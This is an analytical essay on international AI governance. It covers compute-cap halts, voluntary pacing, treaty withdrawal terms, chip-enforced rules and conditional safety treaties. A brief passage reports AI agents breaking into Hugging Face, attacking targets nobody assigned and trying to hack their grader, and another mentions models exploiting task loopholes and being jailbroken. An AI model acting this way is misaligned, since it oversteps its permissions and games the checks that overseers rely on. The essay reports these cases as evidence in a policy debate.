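The limits on chips and training are meant to work together. Suppose someone has the largest group of chips allowed outside declared facilities, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed.

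- Together, the chips deliver 16 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
- They reach 10²² FLOP after about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.
- They reach 10²⁴ FLOP after about 156 million seconds, or five years.

So the owner could fairly easily do a run that should have been reported, but a prohibited one would take a very long time. Both runs are shorter under MIRI's own assumptions. If the chips use 8-bit numbers, which they process faster, and run at half their rated speed, the reportable run takes 7.3 days and the prohibited one takes two years. Ten owners working together would need only a tenth of the time. The draft forbids them to link their chips for this purpose, but inspectors would have to detect the link.

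Better algorithms shrink the margin much further. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level has fallen by a factor of three each year. After *t* years at that rate, a developer would need only 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP to reach the capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The table applies this to the same sixteen chips.

| Years of progress in algorithms | Compute for the same capability | Time on 16 chips |
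|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 201 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7 days |

After five years, the owner could train a model in a week that is as capable as the ones the draft now prohibits, without having to report it and without anyone violating the agreement.

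Governments could lower the limits every year to make up for this. But to keep the five-year barrier, they would have to cut the number of unmonitored chips from 16 to about 5 after one year, and to fewer than 2 after two years. After two and a half years, a single H100 would exceed the limit. MIRI already expects groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. If progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't think anyone should monitor those.

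Progress in algorithms isn't smooth either. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress. Another invention like that could undermine the limits before anyone had time to change them.

A halt based on compute alone would therefore last a few years at most. Adding a research ban could extend it, but the agreement would then depend on controlling what people think about and write down, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips. MIRI argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That might well work against large research groups, but it seems less likely to work against a few researchers with a good idea and a government that wants to hide them.

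### The argument for a halt

MIRI's argument has four premises: the risk of extinction is unacceptably high, researchers don't yet know how to reduce it enough, a country that stops alone gains little time, and the leading countries could stop together.

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. These estimates are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so they can't be checked against a record as estimates of plane crashes can. But the argument doesn't depend on the 10% figure. Governments demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.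 By that standard, even a 1% risk would be enormous.

The premise about research concerns alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Developers don't write a model's goals into it line by line. They train it until it behaves well, and they can't fully explain why it does. In 2025, users could still talk models into breaking their rules, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system that graded them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reports that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

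These incidents are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but not that the problem will take decades to solve. AI companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, which could make a short pause enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use, and that researchers might not be able to tell whether the help was honest. They concede that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. They also think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough.

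The premise about stopping alone is easier to accept. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The most dangerous work would then continue in a country that had refused to stop.

Whether the leading countries could stop together depends partly on whether they could detect secret data centres. Sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption, and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000, but MIRI isn't sure about those with 1,000. On the assumption used above, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the ceiling in about a month but would need almost eight years for a training run a hundred times larger. A small secret site could therefore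 break the rule long before it undermined the agreement's purpose, unless its owners also had better algorithms.

The 2025 draft would stop development before AI can automate AI research. If such systems already exist, governments would have to control how people use them as well as what they train, which MIRI expects to require more invasive measures. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, a halt would already need stricter rules than the draft contains.

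The premise is weakest on political will. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they suggest introducing the agreement in stages until then. The draft itself can do little to bring about that change.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede several drawbacks to their proposal. The world would do without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers.

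A halt could sacrifice very large benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The draft would let people keep using existing models and let companies build new systems for narrow purposes such as medicine. That would save part of the benefit, though how much depends on whether the cures would come from narrow tools or general-purpose AI, which nobody knows. If the halt lasted for decades, as MIRI thinks it might have to, many people could die of diseases that AI would have cured. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh those deaths, but only for someone who thinks a halt would reduce that risk.

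The worry about power is that the agreement would let governments track researchers, concentrate computing in a few places and decide who may train AI. MIRI replies that the alternative is worse, because a company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might control it. This is a strong reply to people who expect superintelligence soon and think people will be able to control it, but it gives those who doubt it is coming little reason to accept surveillance. Sharing control between countries and defining the powers narrowly would help in either case.

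States could still cheat, secretly or openly. Because the draft doesn't require chips to be destroyed, a government could openly leave the agreement and start a large training run at once. If states destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a government that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI rejected that option because it would cost too much and would end the safe use of existing AI. The draft relies instead on other states to respond, first with diplomacy and sanctions and eventually with whatever means they have to disrupt the project. A leader might still believe that a rival was secretly close to superintelligence and decide to race. Scher and colleagues admit that they can't say how well their measures would prevent this.

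People who reject this estimate of the risk have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt. MIRI argues that they might still support one because of unemployment, misuse or war. But someone worried only about unemployment would probably prefer a less drastic remedy.

Some people who accept that the risk is high still oppose a halt. Amodei once put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, as Scher and colleagues point out. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he argues that the risk depends on developers' choices, and that the right ones can make it very small. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He and MIRI therefore disagree mainly about whether careful companies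 can reduce the danger while they continue to build more capable systems.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Several public appeals have been less detailed or less strict than MIRI's draft. On 22 October 2025, a month before that draft, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), its supporters included the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute's page for the statement has since recorded more than 71,000 signatures.

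The one-sentence statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Scientific consensus alone would therefore not be enough to lift the ban. The statement sets no ceiling, provides for no inspectors and lists no countries, so it is compatible with very different policies. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets it as ruling out actions with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. On that reading, it is a conditional ban on the last step, whereas MIRI would also stop the steps before it.

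The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, is more cautious. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated research could speed up AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

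The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development but leaves open when to use it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the signatories wanted the government to slow AI down. Mowshowitz corrected this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, noting that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow anything, which probably explains why so many did. OpenAI told Gold that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field.

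By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models are worth studying, he argued, and an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
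2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His second essay outlined legislation based on this idea. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the legislation would let government authorities block models they consider unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, so pacing would become a halt for any company that could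 not meet them.

The waiting period would probably gain less time than Amodei wants. Even if each wait delayed the next model by a full 90 days, it would take four generations of models to gain one year and eight to gain two. In practice, developers would do other useful work while they waited, so the delay would be shorter. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and at that rate it would take 26 generations to gain a year. So most of the effect would have to come from the safety thresholds.

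A speed limit also needs a measure of speed. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Unlike a limit on compute, it would reflect better algorithms. Because it can only be measured once training has begun, it would suit a speed limit better than a ban on starting. It might also miss abilities that a model gains in later training.

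### Who disagrees with pacing

Some critics want more. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, responded to Amodei's second essay by demanding a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams reported that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do this. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, while its safety standard is "still woefully inadequate".

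Others doubt that anyone could check a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic says it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches pointed out that only Anthropic knew the original date. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and so may continue during the 14-day wait. Evaluators inside the company could answer much of this criticism if they were free to publish their findings.

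Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call to pace frontier AI development but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse by customers but would not address the danger that worries Amodei most, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

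The US and Chinese governments, which matter most here, were not persuaded. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

The Chinese objection has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, and that he supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. China would be agreeing to slow down while remaining behind. MIRI's halt would hold both countries to the same limit and give up the American lead, which should make it more attractive to Beijing and harder for Washington to accept.

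## How firmly restrictions are fixed and when they end

A restriction on AI may have to outlast the leaders who agree to it. MIRI thinks a halt could need to last for decades, and few governments stay in office that long. Later leaders can reverse a commitment. Finke recounts how the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined, and later gave notice that it would withdraw again.

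Enshrining a rule means making it hard to undo, so that it stays in force even if a later government dislikes it. Two governments could agree on a compute cap but disagree on whether to enshrine it. One might want to review the cap every year, while the other wants to prevent its successors from changing it. Enshrining a good rule protects it from impatience and lobbying, but nobody yet knows which limits on AI are good, and a bad one would be just as hard to undo.

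Governments can entrench a rule by legal, political or technical means. A legal method limits when a state may leave the agreement. A political method lets states leave but deters them with the threat of sanctions, lost trade or a damaged reputation. A technical method makes the forbidden act physically difficult, for example through AI chips designed to block it. A determined government can break a law or accept the political consequences, but a technical lock stops it until someone finds a way around the lock.

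The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has no end date, and a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these exit terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. But the terms rely on law and politics, and nothing physical enforces them, so a government willing to defy the other parties could keep its chips.

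### What the law of treaties allows

The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. A treaty binds the state, whoever governs it, and a state can't use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. A new government therefore inherits its predecessors' treaties and needs a lawful way out. Three articles matter most:

- Under Article 54, a state may leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
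- Article 56 covers treaties without any provision for ending or leaving them. A state can't leave one of these unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. If it does have the right, it must give at least twelve months' notice.
- Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A state can leave on this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state whose own breach caused the change can't rely on it.

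Treaties of "unlimited duration" usually still let states withdraw, so governments that want a very firm rule should leave out the exit clause, as the drafters of the UN Charter did.

Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a non-party gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. That seems doubtful, because researchers already discuss this danger at length and the parties would almost certainly have foreseen it. If they want a non-party's progress to release them, they should write that into the treaty.

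Even without an exit clause, a state would not have to keep complying while another party cheated. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes everyone's position. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would probably qualify, if the state suspending the treaty could prove it.

### What happened to four arms treaties

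| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | Two years, with no reason required | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later |
| NPT, in force from 1970 | 25 years, then indefinite from 1995 | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed it, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003 |
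| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | The parties extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |

Some summaries of these terms contain mistakes. Finke gives the NPT's notice period for withdrawal as six months, but Article X requires three. Finke also dates Japan's notice on the naval treaty to the end of a "24-year period", but Article XXIII allowed that treaty to end on 31 December 1936 at the earliest.

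The NPT, the ABM Treaty and New START have nearly the same exit clause. A state may leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". MIRI's draft copies the clause, and so does *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Miotti and Wasil that requires six months' notice.

The ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, shows how little the clause requires. The treaty had unlimited duration, but one government with a different view of missile defence was able to end it. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the United States from building defences against terrorists and "rogue states". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, he had promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments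 first, but his administration never proposed any. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, confirms that the notice period was six months.

The NPT has lasted much longer. In 1995, its parties agreed without a vote to continue it indefinitely, according to the summary *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011). North Korea is the only state that has used the exit clause, although leaving legally requires only three months' notice. The political consequences of leaving probably do more than the notice requirement to keep the other parties in. They did not stop North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions. Many parties still don't recognise its withdrawal.

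Russia accused the United States of non-compliance with New START and suspended its own participation, while formally remaining a party. Because Russia never used the treaty's exit clause, even the strictest withdrawal terms would not have prevented the suspension.

The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships, was the hardest of the four to leave legally because no party could do so before the end of 1936. It was nevertheless the only one that a party could end without giving a reason. Finke considers it a relative success but notes that several parties violated it in spirit or outright, so parties can still be tempted to cheat on a treaty they cannot legally leave.

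### Rules that chips enforce

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a technical way to enshrine rules. In their proposal, each AI chip comes with a tamper-resistant "guarantee processor" that checks what the chip is doing. This processor could, for example, refuse to train a model above a compute threshold unless the model passes certain safety tests. The simplest version would work like this:

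1. Manufacturers install the cryptographic keys of the "approvers", probably a few major states or blocs, in every guarantee processor.
2. When the approvers want to change the rules, they negotiate an update and each of them signs it.
3. The processor accepts the update only if it carries all their signatures.
4. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months. A chip without a valid update locks down.
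5. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

If negotiations fail and a chip's rules expire, its owner can't use the chip, whereas an expired treaty leaves everyone free to build what they like. A later government that dislikes the rules therefore gains nothing by refusing to sign. It could make new chips without the guarantee processor, but no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so other states would have time to react.

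States could vote on updates instead of requiring unanimity. If an update needs *k* out of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it. For example, if an update needs seven out of ten votes, a state needs four to block it. The other states could outvote a state with fewer votes and adopt a rule that mainly slows down that state's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto.

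To limit the damage from a deadlock, the designers could add a restrictive baseline ruleset. When its update expired, a chip would return to these rules instead of locking down. The baseline would always permit small computations, and perhaps the use of models that the approvers had once judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later update could take these uses away. They think it would be very difficult to build into early versions.

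They also discuss a "ratchet", which allows the rules to become more permissive but never stricter. The easiest way to create one is to make updates optional, since owners would install only those that give them more freedom. A ratchet might suit the period after a major AI disaster, when governments agree that the danger is real but disagree about how large it is. Chips would start by refusing all computations above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned more. But permissions can't be withdrawn under this kind of ratchet. If the original rules prove too lax, as they may once algorithms improve, nobody can tighten them, and nobody can force owners to install a fix for a security flaw.

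Even without a ratchet, a bad rule can remain in place if every approver has a veto. The approver most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules can become. A state that is behind in AI could also refuse to lift a cap after researchers had solved the safety problem, simply because the cap holds back its rival.

A hidden flaw in the chips would be worse still. A state that discovered how to disable the rules on its own chips could then refuse to sign any changes to the rules on other states' chips. It would be the only state not bound by the agreement until its rivals managed to free their own. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make key states reject such a system. A state could also commit a simpler fraud by signing a stricter update in public while secretly extending the old rules for some of its data centres. Chips that can prove which rules they are running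 would help, unless the state claims to have lost some of them.

For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie think a system would probably be more stable if chips only provided evidence of what they had done, rather than enforcing the rules. The other parties could then respond as soon as they detected a violation. This analysis is a fairly strong argument against fixing rules in hardware, at least until states trust the hardware.

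### Finke's conditions for lifting a cap

The parties could decide in advance what would justify loosening a rule, instead of making it permanent. Finke calls this a relaxation condition, and uses "termination condition" for one that ends the whole agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed has a test for when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out what happens if a state wants to leave before then.

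Finke's July 2026 analysis assumes that NATO's members and China have accepted a cap on training compute, which they could raise in steps. In this scenario, some non-parties have a much smaller but still significant ability to develop frontier AI. The parties can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. They fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect it to bring large economic gains.

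Finke judges each condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy: it should hold only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper.
- Verifiability: the parties should be able to tell without ambiguity whether it holds.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state should keep a plausible way out if its assessment of AI changes.
- Precedent: states should have used it successfully before.

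Accuracy matters most on this view, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Finke grades seven kinds of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
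| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

The grades are one author's qualitative judgement, and some are open to dispute. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. The high rating for the verifiability of an absence of incidents also looks generous, since Finke admits that it may be unclear whether the AI or its user caused the harm. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause incidents. And a few incident-free years under a cap would be weak evidence that AI would stay safe without one.

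"Preparedness" covers both AI safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It scores best on accuracy, but nobody knows how to define how much is enough. A council of experts could decide, though governments might disagree with its tolerance for risk or the dangers it emphasised. Another option is a technical test. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, but none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

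Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the proposals after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

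The precedent is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they knew which restrictions they needed. The Montreal Protocol set the restrictions two years later. Finke's proposal would apply restrictions from the start, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did, and would leave only the conditions for lifting them to be decided later.

The recommendation is that the agreement "should end after 5 years" unless the parties consent to extend it. A government that wants to end the cap could therefore reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Letting a chosen group of parties decide, as Finke suggests, would weaken this veto. If the cap instead stayed in force until the parties agreed to lift it, whoever benefits from the cap would hold the veto. AI companies that expected the cap to expire could spend the last year preparing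 for much larger training runs.

### A non-party with enough chips

Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a non-party that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties would need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of one that uses a gigawatt of power takes twelve. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

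Suppose the parties already have data centres and both sides take equally long to train a model. The parties' lead is then the time the non-party needs to build its data centres, minus both the notice period and the time that passes before a party gives notice.

| Months before a party gives notice | 4 months to build, 4 months' notice | 12 months to build, 4 months' notice | 12 months to build, 12 months' notice |
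|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level | 8 months ahead | Level |
| 2 | 2 months behind | 6 months ahead | 2 months behind |
| 4 | 4 months behind | 4 months ahead | 4 months behind |

So a four-month notice period works well against a slow builder, but it works against the fastest one only if a party detects the project on the first day and gives notice immediately. MIRI's twelve-month period would at best leave the parties level with the non-party, but under its draft they are expected to stop the non-party, by force if necessary, instead of racing it.

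The result also depends on the cap. Finke assumes a cap roughly equal to a single American data centre's share of a current frontier training run. MIRI's ceiling is much lower. About 1,000 chips could reach it in a month, and they might fit in an existing building. Four months' notice would then be far too slow, although a model trained at the ceiling would be no more powerful than ones the parties already have. Training with a hundred times more compute in the same month would take about 100,000 chips, which the parties would probably notice early.

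Even then, the parties could agree to amend the treaty under Article 39 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* and raise the cap together instead of withdrawing. The right to withdraw individually matters only when they disagree, so in practice it protects a state from the other parties' refusal to raise the cap as much as from the non-party. Once one major party leaves, the others have little reason to stay, and the race that the agreement was meant to prevent resumes with one more competitor.

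The clause also allows withdrawal in many other situations, because each state judges for itself what counts as extraordinary. A new government could leave because it disliked the cap, much as Bush left the ABM Treaty. Legally, the restriction would bind each party only until four months after it decided to leave. A departing state could spend those months buying chips and preparing data centres, since the cap limits only training.

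Those four months still have some value. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of when a state would gain by abandoning an agreement. Let *W* be the value of winning the race relative to staying in the agreement, *d* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to leave would win. A state gains by leaving if *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* is greater than 1. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, it needs more than about a 74% chance of winning. If *W* is 2, it needs only about 56%. Public notice lowers *p* because all the parties can prepare at the same time, which removes the advantage of surprise. It doesn't remove an existing lead, so the clause is most tempting for the state that is already ahead.

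A four-month exit therefore protects each party from being trapped, but it leaves the agreement unable to bind later governments effectively. A narrower clause would fit Finke's reasoning better, since Finke would include no right of withdrawal if no non-party could develop frontier AI. The treaty could define the extraordinary event as a non-party's possession of more than a stated number of chips, and require the agreement's inspectors to confirm it. A government could then leave quickly if the danger was real, but would have to break the treaty openly if it had only changed its mind. States that value their freedom to leave would resist this, and slow confirmation could use up the months the clause is meant to save.

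## Common safety standards for development that continues

Under a common safety standard, companies may keep building more capable AI as long as developers in every participating country take the same minimum precautions. Suppose a company wants to train a model ten times larger than its last one. A halt would forbid the training run, and a red line would forbid it only if the model might gain a banned capability. Under a common standard, the company could go ahead once it had secured its servers, let outsiders test the model and prepared for emergencies.

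The same threshold can therefore be used for different goals. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests the same threshold but would require a licence for runs above it. An agreement can also combine a standard with a halt. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes standards for large systems and an international limit on computation that developers could not exceed, whatever precautions they took.

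Governments already publish standards of this kind at home. In October 2026, US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The same month, the European Union (EU) recognised a first technical standard under its AI Act, which covers quality management by providers of high-risk systems. The standard is voluntary, but the EU presumes that providers who follow it meet the Act's rules on quality management. Neither document limits how capable a system may become.

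### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would turn such precautions into international obligations. It relies on AI safety institutes, the national bodies that test advanced models, and would work like this:

1. The institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it over time. They may add other measures.
2. The institutes or other public bodies test every model above the threshold, at intervals during its development. They see at least some of the model's inner workings, as well as its answers.
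3. Auditors, who could come from accredited private firms, check the developer's security and governance. They look at whether attackers could steal the model, how the company manages risks, and whether its staff put safety first.
4. If an institute finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state must make sure that its development pauses.
5. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing they use. Governments track sales of AI chips and allow inspections, perhaps by an international body.

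The pause applies to one model, so other developers can continue. Unlike some earlier proposals, the one by Scholefield and colleagues doesn't exempt an international research laboratory. They also say the parties would need to include the United States and China.

The treaty is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. It says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But it requires a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. Many tests will not settle the question either way. Development would then stop under the first reading and continue under the second, so the negotiators would have to choose between them.

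Each country would also have to trust the others' testers. Scholefield and colleagues expect that only a country's own institute may get the access and security clearance to test that country's models thoroughly, so they want institutes to recognise each other's results. For example, the United States would have to accept a Chinese institution's results for Chinese models, and vice versa.

### How earlier proposals differ

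Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023. These include the licensing scheme of Trager and colleagues and drafts by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by the campaigner Tolga Bilge, by the campaign group PauseAI, and by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues. The table gives the level at which each would start to regulate models. The cost column assumes that an H100 chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier calculation for sixteen chips, and rents for $2 an hour.

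| Proposal | Threshold | Cost of chips for such a run | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | $1,400 | Regulation, and above 10²⁴ FLOP only a multinational consortium may develop models |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | Only a joint laboratory may develop models, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | Developers need licences |
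| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | Tests for dangerous capabilities decide whether work may continue |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "Tolerable" risk | No fixed level | Only a joint laboratory may develop models, and nobody may go beyond "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist |

The numerical thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. The lowest would bring a student with a modest grant under international oversight, while the highest would affect only well-funded organisations. Several of these proposals are also partial halts, because they forbid ordinary companies from going above a certain level, however careful they are.

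The proposals also differ on what evidence is needed. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, ideally by showing how a system reaches its conclusions, though they concede nobody can do this yet. Luca Righetti assumes governments will need proof of danger before they act. He suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help. Such a trial would be slow and dangerous to run in full, and a model could be harmful in ways the trial didn't cover.

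Views also differ on the legal form. Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty whose parties fill in the details later through protocols. Others doubt that governments will agree on any treaty soon and would instead build on existing organisations and voluntary standards.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, after checking that their laws meet the international standards and that their regulators enforce them. They sketch three licences that a certified country might require:

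- one for developing and deploying a model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP;
- one for companies that train models above a certain size, which would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules before;
- one for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

A small country that couldn't afford its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but the country would still have to punish violations itself.

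The main penalty for uncertified countries is lost trade. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two versions. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to impose these restrictions. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified, so enforcement is automatic and governments would have to act together to avoid it. Harack sees it as an advantage that neither version needs a treaty.

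Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground planes, but the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight is inadequate. China and the EU have related policies. After a critical audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, several countries sent experts to help it improve.

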